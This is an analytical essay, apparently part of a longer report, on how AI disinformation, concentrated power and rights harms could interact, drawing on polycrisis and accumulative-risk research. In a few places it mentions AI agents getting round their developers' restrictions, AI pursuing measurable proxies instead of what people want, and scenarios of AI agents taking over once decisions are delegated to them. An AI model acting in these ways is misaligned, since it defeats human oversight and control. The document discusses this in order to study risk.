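# How AI Disinformation, Concentrated Power and Rights Harms Reinforce One Another

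## The three kinds of harm and what it means for them to interact

Disinformation, the concentration of power and violations of people's rights are three of the harms that researchers attribute to artificial intelligence (AI). All three are much older than computers, but AI affects them by lowering the cost of work that used to need many paid people, such as writing propaganda or watching a crowd. The effects on all three can appear in one country within the same few years. MIT researchers maintain a catalogue of AI risks that includes each of these harms, but a list doesn't show whether they make one another worse. Answering that question requires first defining what "worse" means and what the comparison is.

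Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. When a person who believes the content passes it on, it becomes misinformation, so a single fabricated story often becomes both. The main AI example is text from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce it cheaply and in bulk. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Bales cites studies that by early 2025 had found such text about as persuasive as human writing. But Bales adds that disinformation campaigns had plausibly done little to change election results up to then.

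Power concentration is a shift of economic, political or military control to fewer people, firms or states. Developers in a few countries, mainly the United States and China, build most of the advanced AI models, and investment is similarly concentrated, so a few states may gain most of the wealth and military advantage. Power can also concentrate within a country if software replaces paid work, because income then moves from workers to the owners of capital, and ownership of capital is already very unequal.

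A rights harm is an injury to an interest that law or morality protects, such as privacy, free expression or equal treatment. Facial recognition is a current example. Video surveillance once needed a person to watch the footage, but police can now use software to identify individual protesters in a crowd. This takes away those protesters' privacy and gives other people a reason not to protest.

The categories overlap. A government that identifies and arrests protesters violates their rights and may also be tightening its hold on power. An analyst who counts the same arrests under both categories will overstate the total harm.

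### Six links

Each harm can act on each of the other two, which makes six directed links.

| From | To | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Power concentration | Voters and officials who cannot agree on the facts are slow to stop a firm or leader who is gathering control. |
| Disinformation | Rights harm | False claims about a group win support for laws or policing that single it out. |
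| Power concentration | Disinformation | Whoever controls the main channels can fill them with propaganda, while independent reporters lose the income that pays for checking it. |
| Power concentration | Rights harm | A government or firm without rivals pays little for spying on people or treating them unequally. |
| Rights harm | Disinformation | Surveillance supplies the personal data for aiming false messages, and censorship silences people who would correct them. |
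| Rights harm | Power concentration | Police who can identify protesters can break up opposition to the people in charge. |

These arguments are about what could happen, and some are better supported than others. The economic half of the link from power concentration to disinformation is the most carefully worked out. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, start from the fact that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Journalists and researchers have been able to earn a living only because of copyright, secrecy, public funding, or the difficulty of extracting insight from many documents. AI removes much of that difficulty. The firms with the most data and capital can then profit from what others publish, which gives the others less reason to publish.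 The public supply of knowledge shrinks, and the largest actors gain both the means and the motive to manipulate what remains. The position paper relies on economic theory and history, and does not measure how far this process has gone.

Several of these links can also arise in a second way. Bales suggests that people alienated by inequality may be easier to deceive, so concentrated wealth could make disinformation more effective even if no propagandist owns a channel. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, expect that large-scale algorithmic discrimination could cause economic losses that deepen existing imbalances of power, so a rights harm could shift control even where the police identify nobody.

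One harm can affect another in two ways. For example, surveillance might produce more disinformation, or it might make the same amount of disinformation more damaging. In the second case, the two harms interact.

### Interaction, and why it depends on the scale

Let H stand for the amount of harm in a society, or for the chance of some bad outcome. The interaction between harms A and B is

H(A and B) − H(A) − H(B) + H(neither)

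The last term adds back the background harm that a society has with neither A nor B. H(A) and H(B) each include this harm, so subtracting both removes it twice, although H(A and B) included it only once. The result is the extra harm from A and B together, minus the extra harm from A alone and the extra harm from B alone. A positive result means that A and B together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. VanderWeele and Knol (2014) explain this measure for epidemiologists in *A Tutorial on Interaction*. An epidemiologist might use it with smoking as A, asbestos as B and the risk of lung cancer as H.

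Suppose the chance that a government cancels an election is 1% with neither harm, 2% with harm A alone, 3% with harm B alone and 6% with both. A adds 1 percentage point and B adds 2, so without interaction the two together would add 3. They add 5, so the interaction on this additive scale is 2 points. On a multiplicative scale there is no interaction, because A doubles the risk, B triples it, and the two together multiply it by six.

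Both calculations are correct, but with real data one can show a positive interaction and the other a negative one. VanderWeele and Knol use figures from a 1986 study in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The interaction is strongly positive by subtraction, at about 3 percentage points. It is negative by ratios because smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, so the two together would be expected to multiply it by 53, but they multiply it by only 41.

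They also cite a mathematical result that if A and B each affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Someone who says "these harms interact" without naming the scale has therefore said little more than that both harms matter.

The additive scale, which subtracts one risk from another, is the better guide to where to spend limited effort. In the election example, removing B lowers the chance of cancellation from 3% to 1% in a society without A, and from 6% to 2% in a society with A. The two policies are equal on the ratio scale, since each cuts the risk by two thirds. But across a hundred such societies, the first prevents two cancelled elections and the second prevents four. VanderWeele and Knol make the same point with asbestos: clearing it from smokers' homes first saves more lives, but someone who went by the risk ratios would start with non-smokers' homes.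 Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*, quote the STROBE statement, a 2007 guideline for reporting epidemiological studies, which describes a consensus in favour of the additive scale for public health and clinical decisions.

The four numbers are hard to measure. Epidemiologists can find large groups of people with neither exposure, with one, with the other and with both, but there are too few societies to group this way. A country with heavy AI surveillance but little AI disinformation will also differ from its neighbours in many other respects. Experiments on individuals can measure all four numbers properly, though mostly for small outcomes such as a changed opinion. H(A) must also be the harm from A when B is absent. If disinformation tends to bring surveillance with it, the damage in a country full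 of disinformation already includes some damage from surveillance, and using that figure as H(A) will give the wrong value for the interaction.

### Accumulation, common cause, cascade and feedback loop

Writers on AI risk often use "interaction" loosely for several other patterns. Raman and colleagues, for instance, define an intolerable AI risk to include chains of related events and "cascading, secondary, or simultaneous failures". That breadth suits a policy definition, which should leave out nothing dangerous, but it is less useful in an explanation because a regulator would have to respond to each pattern differently.

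Imagine an election in which supporters of the ruling party send AI-written messages falsely claiming that the police report opposition voters to their employers. The police also put facial recognition cameras at polling stations. Either the messages or the cameras alone would keep 10,000 people from voting.

If the messages go only to the countryside and the cameras stand only in the cities, 20,000 people stay at home, and the harms accumulate without interacting. Removing the cameras would bring back 10,000 voters whether or not anyone stopped the messages. If the same towns have both, the cameras make the false claim believable, and 35,000 people stay at home. The interaction accounts for the additional 15,000, and removing either the messages or the cameras would bring back 25,000 voters.

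A common cause is a single factor that produces both harms, even if neither affects the other. For example, AI tools may have become cheap enough for the party to afford the message generator and the police to afford the cameras. Anyone comparing elections would find the messages and cameras together and might conclude that one leads to the other, but banning the cameras would not change the number of messages. A common cause can also make the harms appear to interact. If weak courts allow both harms and also lower turnout on their own, turnout may look unexpectedly low in places that have both, even if the messages and cameras do not interact. Any study that compares countries faces this problem.

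In a cascade, one harm causes a second, which causes a third. The missing votes give the ruling party its victory, the party takes control of the courts and the state broadcaster, and it then repeals the privacy law. Disinformation has led to concentrated power, which has led to a further rights harm. A cascade doesn't require interaction in the formula's sense, since the repeal may hurt people exactly as much as it would have under a party that won honestly. Early action is valuable here for another reason, which is that stopping the messages would have prevented everything that followed.

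The cascade becomes a feedback loop if the last harm makes the first one worse. With the privacy law gone, the party collects data on voters and uses it to target its messages in the next election. Those messages keep more people at home than the previous ones did.

How much a loop matters depends on its gain, g, which is the amount of new harm that one unit of harm brings back after a full trip round. Start with one unit. The first trip returns g units, the second returns g × g, and so on, so that for any g below 1 the total is

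1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

At g = 0.5 the total is 2, so the loop doubles the original harm. At g = 0.9 the total is 10. At g = 1 each trip around the loop adds another unit, so the total grows without limit. Above 1, each trip adds more than the one before.

The total rises more steeply as g approaches 1. Moving g from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total from 2 to 2.5, while moving it from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the total from 10 to 20. A rough estimate of the gain is therefore good enough for a weak loop but nearly useless for a strong one. A loop with a high gain can still be slow. If one trip takes a four-year election cycle, a loop with g = 0.9 needs 24 years to get just past half of its eventual total.

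In a simple loop, g is the product of the strengths of the links. The election story has three links: from disinformation to power, from power to surveillance, and from surveillance back to disinformation. If each link passes on 0.9 units of harm for every unit it receives, g is about 0.73 and the total is 3.7. Halving the strength of any one link lowers g to 0.36 and the total to 1.6. A government that wants to reduce the total harm from a loop can therefore work on whichever link is easiest to weaken, even if the harm started elsewhere.

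In the formula, harm can grow without limit because every trip around the loop returns the same fraction. A real electorate has only so many people to frighten, and courts and journalists push back, so in practice a gain of 1 or more means that the harm grows until something outside the formula stops it. Bales makes a related point about loops among AI harms, such as one that runs from disinformation through unemployment and alienation back to disinformation. These loops are worrying, Bales argues, when the amplification fades slowly, or not at all, from one cycle to the next.

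Interactions can also reduce harm. If the messages and the cameras frighten mostly the same nervous voters, perhaps 14,000 people stay at home instead of 20,000, which makes the interaction −6,000. Such overlap is common when the outcome can happen to a person only once. Bales mentions a more hopeful route, in which dramatic AI accidents lead governments to regulate carefully and the regulation also limits other AI harms. Bales then sets such cases aside to study how things could go badly wrong. This is reasonable for a worst-case analysis, but it leaves the net direction of the interactions unknown.

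### Polycrisis

Several crises that act on one another are usually called a "polycrisis". The French sociologist Edgar Morin and Anne-Brigitte Kern introduced the word in their 1993 book *Terre-Patrie*, where it was only a subheading, according to Patel in *Where the danger lies*. They used it to describe circular processes in which each disaster makes the others worse. *From Crisology to Polycrisis*, a history of the concept, records that the 1999 English translation replaced the noun with an adjective, "polycrisical". In the 2010s Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, applied "polycrisis" to Europe's overlapping troubles. The historian Adam Tooze made the word famous with a *Financial Times* column in 2022, and by January 2023 it was the buzzword of the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos.

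In 2024, Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues gave "polycrisis" a stricter, causal meaning. They define a global polycrisis as the "causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that seriously worsens humanity's prospects. Crises that merely coincide do not qualify. As in the interaction formula, the combined harm must differ from the sum of the harms the crises would have done separately, and it will usually be greater. The entanglement can take several forms, including shared underlying causes, domino effects and feedback loops. They also reserve "crisis" for sudden events that hurt many people in a short time. They call a slow build-up, such as rising inequality, a "stress", meaning a pressure that makes a system easier to destabilise. By these definitions, much of what people fear from AI, especially the gradual concentration of wealth, would begin as a stress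 and become a crisis only later, if at all.

The word "polycrisis" has irritated many people. Gideon Rachman, a *Financial Times* columnist, asked whether it meant anything more than many bad things happening at once and able to affect one another. The historian Niall Ferguson called the idea an illusion. Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and Janzwood answered in *Earth's polycrisis is no mere illusion* that today's crises do far more harm together than they would separately, and that specialists who each study one crisis cannot see why the crises have become entangled.

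This reply works as a defence of the concept. In a polycrisis, solving one crisis should ease the others, whereas if the world just has many crises at once, solving one leaves the others unchanged. Evidence could in principle show which is true. The reply is weaker as proof that the world is in a polycrisis. The figures that Homer-Dixon and colleagues give for faster warming, and their list of disease outbreaks that spread from animals, show single crises getting worse. Only the further claim that warming makes such outbreaks more likely connects the two.

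Drezner (2023), in *Are we headed toward a “polycrisis”?*, offers a better objection than Rachman's. Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, accepts that the concept means something but disputes the assumption that crises generally aggravate each other. The concept's proponents also hold that the systems involved are too complex to predict, and if so, they have no grounds for assuming that crises will make each other worse. Drezner gives two counterexamples. China's "zero Covid" lockdowns were a social and economic disaster, but by holding down Chinese demand they helped keep inflation elsewhere from getting worse. And when Russia cut energy exports to Europe after invading Ukraine, an unusually mild autumn and winter, probably connected to climate change, left Europe with plenty of fuel.

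Drezner also points out that a century ago the world had a devastating war, an influenza pandemic, hyperinflation and democracies turning inward. That counts against the idea that the present is unprecedented, but hardly against the idea that crises interact, since troop movements and wartime censorship helped the influenza to spread. The researchers he criticises had conceded that crises might dampen one another, but thought they were more likely to amplify one another. Two cases of dampening show that we need evidence in each case to tell which effect occurs, but they are far too few to show which is more common.

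## Arguments that combined AI harms could end in catastrophe

Several researchers have argued that the harms from AI could combine to cause an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Examples include human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dictatorship that never ends. The arguments draw on all six links between disinformation, concentrated power and rights harms, as well as other harms such as cyberattacks and unemployment. Because the arguments are theoretical, they can show that a chain of events is possible and where it might be interrupted, but not how likely it is.

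Earlier versions of the argument treated AI as something that worsens other dangers. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrowed Ord's term "risk factor", meaning a condition that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to one. A war between great powers is the usual example, since it might push the countries involved towards nuclear or biological weapons. The paper's causal graph linked existing AI to nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and uncontrolled AI through its effects on cybersecurity, on the information people receive, and on the balance of power among states, corporations and citizens. One path leads from recommendation algorithms through false claims about vaccines to a worse response to the next pandemic. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside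 (2023) sorted the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, accidents inside organisations and AI systems that escape control. They noted that severe misuse could destabilise society and so make the other dangers more likely.

### The polycrisis model and its assumptions

Bales asks whether the harms from AI could add up to a catastrophe. His polycrisis model has three premises. The first, HARMS, is that AI will cause several distinct harms. The second, INTERACTION, is that these harms together will do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The third, CATASTROPHE, is that the total damage will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe or to be one. He doesn't argue that any of the three is certain. He compares his work to NASA's mission planning, in which engineers study any failure plausible enough to be worth preventing, even if they don't expect it.

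Bales argues that each of the three premises is plausible, but doesn't claim that the conclusion is likely. Even if each premise is plausible, all three together may be unlikely. If HARMS had a 60% chance of being true, and each later premise had a 60% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be only about 22%. A 22% chance of an existential catastrophe would still be alarming.

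He also makes three assumptions about the coming decades. The first is that power stays spread across many governments and companies, so that nobody can defy everyone else combined. He thinks even the United States just after the Cold War could not do that. The second is that change stays slow enough for people to keep up with, at least if they use AI tools and make their institutions more agile. The third is that nobody builds an insatiable AI agent, such as the imaginary "paperclip maximiser", which conquers the world to get material for more paperclips.

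In late 2026 the assumption about many centres of power still looks sound. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimated in the Knight Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that publicly available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. The assumption about pace fits the economy better than research. They also cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. AI's abilities in mathematics and software have grown much faster than those figures suggest, and legislation is changing more slowly than either the economy or AI's abilities.

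The assumption about agents is the hardest to maintain. No paperclip maximiser has appeared, but Bales also assumes that agents will not use radically unexpected methods to reach ordinary goals. Agents that work for long periods with little supervision sometimes get round restrictions in ways their developers never intended. Bales accepts that his assumptions may hold only briefly, but thinks it would be worth getting through even that short period safely.

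### How one harm could weaken the response to the others

HARMS is the easiest premise to accept. Bales lists seven harms: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, lost wages and jobs, and the concentration of wealth and power. Several already exist, and the premise doesn't need all seven. He admits that the count is partly a matter of convenience, since one could always divide disinformation further, even by the day it appears. Counting also affects INTERACTION. An analyst who lists surveillance and targeted disinformation separately may find a strong interaction between them, but it disappears if they list both under "manipulation", even though the damage is the same.

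Bales argues that some harms reduce societal capacity, which is a society's ability to recognise a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. With less capacity, every other harm does more damage. Bales relies on this general mechanism because the seven harms form 21 pairs, and a separate argument for each would be long and uneven.

Suppose that unemployment and cyberattacks would each do 100 units of damage if nobody resisted, and that institutions normally prevent 90% of that damage. Cyberattacks alone then do 10 units. Unemployment also weakens the government, so institutions prevent only 80%, and unemployment alone does 20 units. When both occur, each does 20 units, for a total of 40 instead of 30. The interaction adds 10 units even though unemployment and cyberattacks have no direct connection.

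Bales describes four ways AI harms could reduce capacity, one of which is a broken social contract. He draws on books by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue in different ways that rising inequality leads to unrest. As the gap widens, more people try to join the elite than there are places for. Some of those shut out try to overthrow the system, with support from others whom inequality has alienated. The result can be years of instability or an attempted coup, and a state in that condition governs badly. American employment figures show no sign that mass unemployment has started this process. But inequality can rise even while most people keep their jobs, if income shifts to the owners of capital.

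AI harms could also use up the resources needed to deal with them. During the Covid pandemic, the British government, health service and scientists were so busy that hospitals had little spare capacity at the worst moments. A long series of disasters can also produce "disaster fatigue", in which people become defeatist and stop using even the resources they have. But emergencies don't always weaken a society. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the first internet worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, did billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded with automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and these defences outlasted the attacks.

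Elites may fail to act because they are insulated from the harm. Someone who can pay for a private hospital suffers less when an AI failure shuts the public one, and someone in a gated community suffers less from riots. Bales cites Jared Diamond's argument that this kind of insulation contributed to the collapse of past societies. But money can't protect elites from every harm. The private hospital uses the same electricity grid as the public one, and a politician who loses an election to fabricated videos has a strong reason to act.

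Disinformation contributes by leading people to believe false things or stop believing reliable sources, while AI is changing society so fast that even careful readers struggle to stay informed. People then cannot agree on what the problem is. General distrust is enough to cause this, even if no one's vote changes, so the apparently small effect of disinformation campaigns on elections doesn't settle whether it is happening.

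All four arguments are reasonable, but the mechanism they share can also work in reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that measures to build resilience in one area can strengthen others, and that AI can supply some of these measures. AI can detect intrusions into computer networks, help rewrite old and vulnerable software, and lower the cost of monitoring and compliance in public administration. In the example above, if institutions prevented 95% of the damage instead of 90%, the damage from every harm would halve. Whether the interaction is good or bad overall therefore depends on whether AI increases or reduces institutions' capacity on balance, which nobody has measured.

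Bales accepts that AI could make governments more capable, but he sets aside both this possibility and accidents that prompt regulation. He expects harmful interactions to dominate in scenarios that go badly wrong. This is nearly true by definition, because a scenario would not have gone badly wrong if the helpful interactions had dominated.

History has many examples of harm that led to its own correction, and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) collects some of them. Steamboat owners, mining companies, meatpackers and aircraft makers all once competed by neglecting safety, and stopped when regulation made them bear the cost. Among makers of self-driving cars, Cruise had a worse safety record than Waymo, and losing its licence was a big part of why it fell behind. People know which company to blame when a car crashes, but researchers still dispute how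 much harm social media has done, and regulators have been slow to act.

Someone arrested because of a facial recognition error can point to the error and sue. Nobody can identify the moment when false messages made a country harder to govern, or when a handful of firms became too powerful to regulate. The correction that Bales leaves out is therefore likely to work best against accidents and some rights harms, and worst against disinformation and power concentration.

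### Three routes to catastrophe

CATASTROPHE is the most speculative premise, as Bales says. The first route he describes is extreme concentration of power, which involves all three harms. In this scenario, a few people, firms or states collect most of the benefits of AI. Surveillance and autonomous weapons give autocrats more control than any ruler has had, while disinformation leaves everyone else too divided to pass anti-monopoly laws or take other action. Those who are ahead then use AI to extend their lead. The outcome could be totalitarian states, companies with vast political power, or a world run by two or three countries.

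Concentrated power would have to last to count as an existential catastrophe. Bales says that it might persist for a long time if elites use it to keep control. Past dictatorships and monopolies ended even though the people in charge tried hard to keep their power, so any difference would have to come from the technology, such as an army of machines that cannot mutiny. The argument therefore depends much more on how durable AI-based control would be than on how many harms led up to it.

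This route also fits awkwardly with INTERACTION, in which institutions grow weaker, because a totalitarian state is very capable. Bales answers that state capacity might fall in some countries and rise in others, or that it might fall, allowing a coup, and then rise again under the new rulers. Either is possible, but this answer makes the model harder to test, because neither a stronger state nor a weaker one would count against it.

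Humans could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Firms and governments that let AI make their decisions may outcompete those that don't, so the most powerful organisations would end up delegating nearly everything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) treats this process as an existential risk in its own right. Many of these AI systems would serve the narrow interests of one group, and others would pursue something measurable instead of what people want. Bales gives the example of an academic who raises a citation score by publishing papers with errors, because colleagues will cite those papers when they correct them. A whole economy might pursue the wrong measure in the same way, and by then people might be too unskilled, too divided or too slow to correct it.

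The last route is the familiar one, in which AI agents take over. Sceptics reply that an AI would need to be both extremely capable and extremely hungry for power to do this. Bales argues that a polycrisis lowers both requirements. If a few powerful actors have already handed most decisions to AI, there is less left to seize and an attempt is less risky, so even a system with moderate ambitions might try. He mentions a theory that the Spanish found it easier to conquer large parts of South America, where power was concentrated, than North America, where it was spread out. A takeover seems to contradict his assumption that nobody builds insatiable agents. He answers that his assumptions describe the world at the start, and the harms may change it.

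Mounting harms could make the public more alert to AI, and so make a takeover harder. Bales considers this possibility but doubts that it would leave people better off, because a society in polycrisis has lost much of its ability to act on a warning. That argument works for late warnings, but an early accident, while institutions still function, could prompt precautions that prevent later harms.

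Even if CATASTROPHE were true, the interactions might not be the cause of the catastrophe. Bales words the premise so that it would hold if the harms were severe enough to cause a catastrophe separately. He focuses on cases where the interactions make things much worse, but a critic could accept the premise and still think that governments should deal with each harm on its own.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

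Kasirzadeh (2024), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar position from a different starting point in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She observes that most writing on existential risk from AI describes a decisive event in which someone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and it abruptly destroys or disempowers humanity. She contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually wear down society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. Climate change is similar in that no single emission does noticeable harm but the total does.

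She uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another, and follows a disruption through four steps:

- **Perturbation:** something small goes wrong, such as a software bug in one AI model.
- **Propagation:** the effects spread along existing connections, as when one faulty trade sets off a chain of automated responses in a financial market.
- **Amplification:** the effects grow as they spread, either because other systems build on one system's errors or because the damage feeds back to its source.
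- **Transition:** the system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, as a glass under increasing pressure suddenly shatters.

In the decisive case, a single superintelligence starts the process and affects every part of society, and nothing can resist it. In the accumulative case, many sources of disruption each affect only some parts of society. Society partly recovers along the way, but it is less able to correct itself each time a new disruption occurs.

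Kasirzadeh applies the four steps to three connected parts of the world system: the economy, politics and the military. One of her political examples is a feedback loop between a rights harm and the concentration of power. A government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Each round weakens democratic institutions a little further.

If self-correction weakens over time, a modest event could cause a collapse. When years of disruption have raised the gain of a feedback loop from 0.5 to 0.9, the same shock does five times as much total damage. An observer who looked only at the shock would miss the slow rise in the gain that made the collapse possible. Researchers could in principle check for such a rise, but Kasirzadeh offers reasons to expect one and no measurements.

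### The perfect storm of 2040

To show how the steps might fit together, Kasirzadeh describes an imaginary world in 2040 under the title "The perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI assistants run homes and cities. Personalised propaganda and fabricated videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people can't be sure a message from a friend is genuine. Criminals break into networked household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Democracies spy on their citizens much as autocracies do, and people censor themselves because someone might be watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has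 split into American and Chinese blocs.

In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets collapse in the blackout, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of each other and of their governments to cooperate in restoring order. Under the strain, small faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications become large ones. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate with each other, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

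The scenario suggests that disinformation and surveillance do their worst damage after a blackout they didn't cause, when recovery depends on people believing official instructions and trusting those who give them. A risk assessment that examined disinformation only for its effect on elections would miss this damage.

The story cannot show that accumulated harms cause the collapse, because the attack that triggers it is so large. Simultaneous attacks on the grids of three continents might devastate a healthy society too. To separate the effect of the attack from that of the accumulated harms, one would have to imagine the same attack in a world with trustworthy institutions, and a much smaller attack in the world of 2040. These comparisons correspond to the separate terms in the interaction formula, but the story describes only the case in which everything goes wrong together. Its figures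 for jobs and wealth are invented, and each added detail makes the whole sequence less probable, even as it makes the story more vivid.

Kasirzadeh presents the scenario as a thought experiment, and Bales, who regards her work as complementary to his own, calls it knowingly speculative. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) later extends the idea to the everyday use of AI, where harm might build up through repeated conversations, none of which breaks any rule. It too describes its central scenario as an illustration, not evidence.

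### Recovery and testability

Kasirzadeh raises the objection that humanity has survived every past collapse of a civilisation, and replies that earlier civilisations were much less connected than the modern world. Covid began in one region and within months had disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life around the world.

The reply explains why a modern collapse might be wider, but not why it would be permanent. The world recovered from Covid, which was also a global shock. Connections also help with recovery, since undamaged places can send aid, equipment and knowledge to damaged ones. That help would be missing only if everywhere failed together, as the 2040 scenario assumes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adopts Kasirzadeh's distinction and describes irrecoverable collapse as possible but extremely improbable. It classes mass unemployment, AI surveillance of hundreds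 of millions of people and the failure of democracies under disinformation as catastrophes that generally allow eventual recovery. It classes a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove as an existential catastrophe.

The objection therefore damages Kasirzadeh's hypothesis more than Bales's model. Her hypothesis requires a collapse from which nobody can rebuild, but survivors have always rebuilt. Bales's model depends on a bad order sustaining itself, and its rulers would have both the means and the motive to maintain it. The weak point of his model is the assumption that anyone could acquire that much control.

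Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that a model with so many interacting causes is too complex to be useful. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because the world is complex in the same way. Researchers who accept it can run simulations and build systems to monitor thresholds and early warnings. This is a good answer to someone who prefers the paperclip maximiser for its simplicity, but a realistic model can still be untestable. She concedes that nobody yet knows how to identify the thresholds, map the feedback loops or calculate the combined risk. Her conclusion that there is "no inherent reason" to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one is fair, but it only compares two uncertain hypotheses.

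Some critics would dismiss both accumulative risk and the risk of an uncontrollable superintelligence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks well-known arguments about AI into separate premises, reconstructs the investor Marc Andreessen's view that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, not science. Andreessen is objecting to claims about uncontrollable superintelligence, and his objection is less convincing against accumulative risk, because researchers can test parts of that hypothesis. If resilience really is falling, a country should take longer to recover from each of several similar shocks, such as cyberattacks on its hospitals. If recovery times stayed the same or got shorter while AI harms multiplied, that would count against the hypothesis. Individual links are even easier to test, such as whether people who have seen many fabricated videos become less willing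 to follow genuine emergency instructions. But nobody can test in advance whether a badly weakened society would collapse permanently.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative, arguing that AI is a "normal" technology. They compare it to earlier general-purpose technologies, which changed society profoundly but only as fast as people could build products, reorganise their work and write rules. They therefore expect society to have time to adapt. They also expect humans to keep control of important decisions, because poorly controlled AI is bad for business.

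They address Kasirzadeh's hypothesis directly and agree with much of it. Their own list of risks includes inequality, concentration of power, loss of social trust, pollution of the information ecosystem, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule. They think these matter far more than a superintelligence does. They disagree with her about the cause, since her scenario relies heavily on attackers while they worry about "the current path of capitalism". They also disagree about the outcome, which they consider extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

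Their main support is historical. The Industrial Revolution brought rapid urbanisation, harsh working conditions and exploitation, which gave rise to socialism and Marxism. Societies did adapt, but political upheaval was part of the adaptation, and many workers spent their whole lives in those conditions. The precedent is therefore much stronger evidence that humanity survives such transitions than that the harms stay manageable.

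Narayanan and Kapoor also object to putting numbers on these dangers. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past ones, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules. Neither method works for AI catastrophe, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by factors of ten or more. The same objection applies to their own use of the word "unlikely". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they acknowledge that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them.

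Slow change protects us less from accumulative risk than from a sudden takeover. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Even if it does, the accumulative hypothesis also predicts gradual effects. Time helps only if people use it to repair the damage faster than it builds up.

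Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. But the military is one of the three parts of the system Kasirzadeh describes, her scenario ends in war, and autonomous armies help make the dictatorships Bales describes durable. Commercial pressure discourages carelessness among makers of self-driving cars, but it doesn't restrain militaries in the same way.

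For civilian AI, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and carry on. This includes protecting the free press and fair labour markets, building early warning systems, and giving defenders good AI tools. They prefer it to nonproliferation, which would restrict powerful AI to a few licensed developers. Such restrictions might keep a dangerous model from terrorists, but they would also concentrate the market, and if everyone depends on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all. In the 2000s, worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience has a drawback too, since releasing models openly would make a superintelligence harder to contain if someone built one. Remedies can therefore interact as harms do, and a measure against misuse may increase the concentration of power.

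The reply depends on governments and companies building resilience, which requires the same societal capacity that Bales expects AI to damage. Kapoor and Narayanan raised a related concern in their May 2026 essay. They called the US government's resilience efforts so far underwhelming, and blamed decades of accumulated veto points and procedure for hobbling the state. Even measures that all sides support, such as transparency requirements and legal protection for safety researchers, had led to no concrete federal action. AI did not cause that weakness, but weak institutions let more harm through whatever the cause, so the concession supports half of INTERACTION. It leaves open whether AI is weakening institutions further.

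British financial regulation is more encouraging. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority has ruled out special rules for AI, so banks must meet the existing requirement to keep important services running through a disruption. A separate regime will soon let regulators supervise the major AI and cloud providers that many banks depend on. Narayanan and Kapoor hope for this kind of adaptation. But firms have paid less attention to what happens when their AI stops working than to whether it is trustworthy, and some of their backup plans exist only on paper.

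Adopting AI can make a system more fragile. In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, a specialist in food and water security warned that farmers lose resilience when they rely too heavily on any single technique, because resilience comes from a variety of crops and methods. In a survey described in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure* (2026), most respondents said that society still needs to build a coordinated system of resilience for AI. More than 80% expected AI to play a significantly larger part in people's lives within ten years, which would limit the time to build that system.

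## How AI could weaken several checks on power at once

Bales and Kasirzadeh expect AI harms to weaken institutions in general. Three other groups of researchers describe how AI could weaken particular checks on power. A check is anything that can stop people in charge from doing as they like, such as a court, an election, a newspaper or a soldier who may refuse an order.

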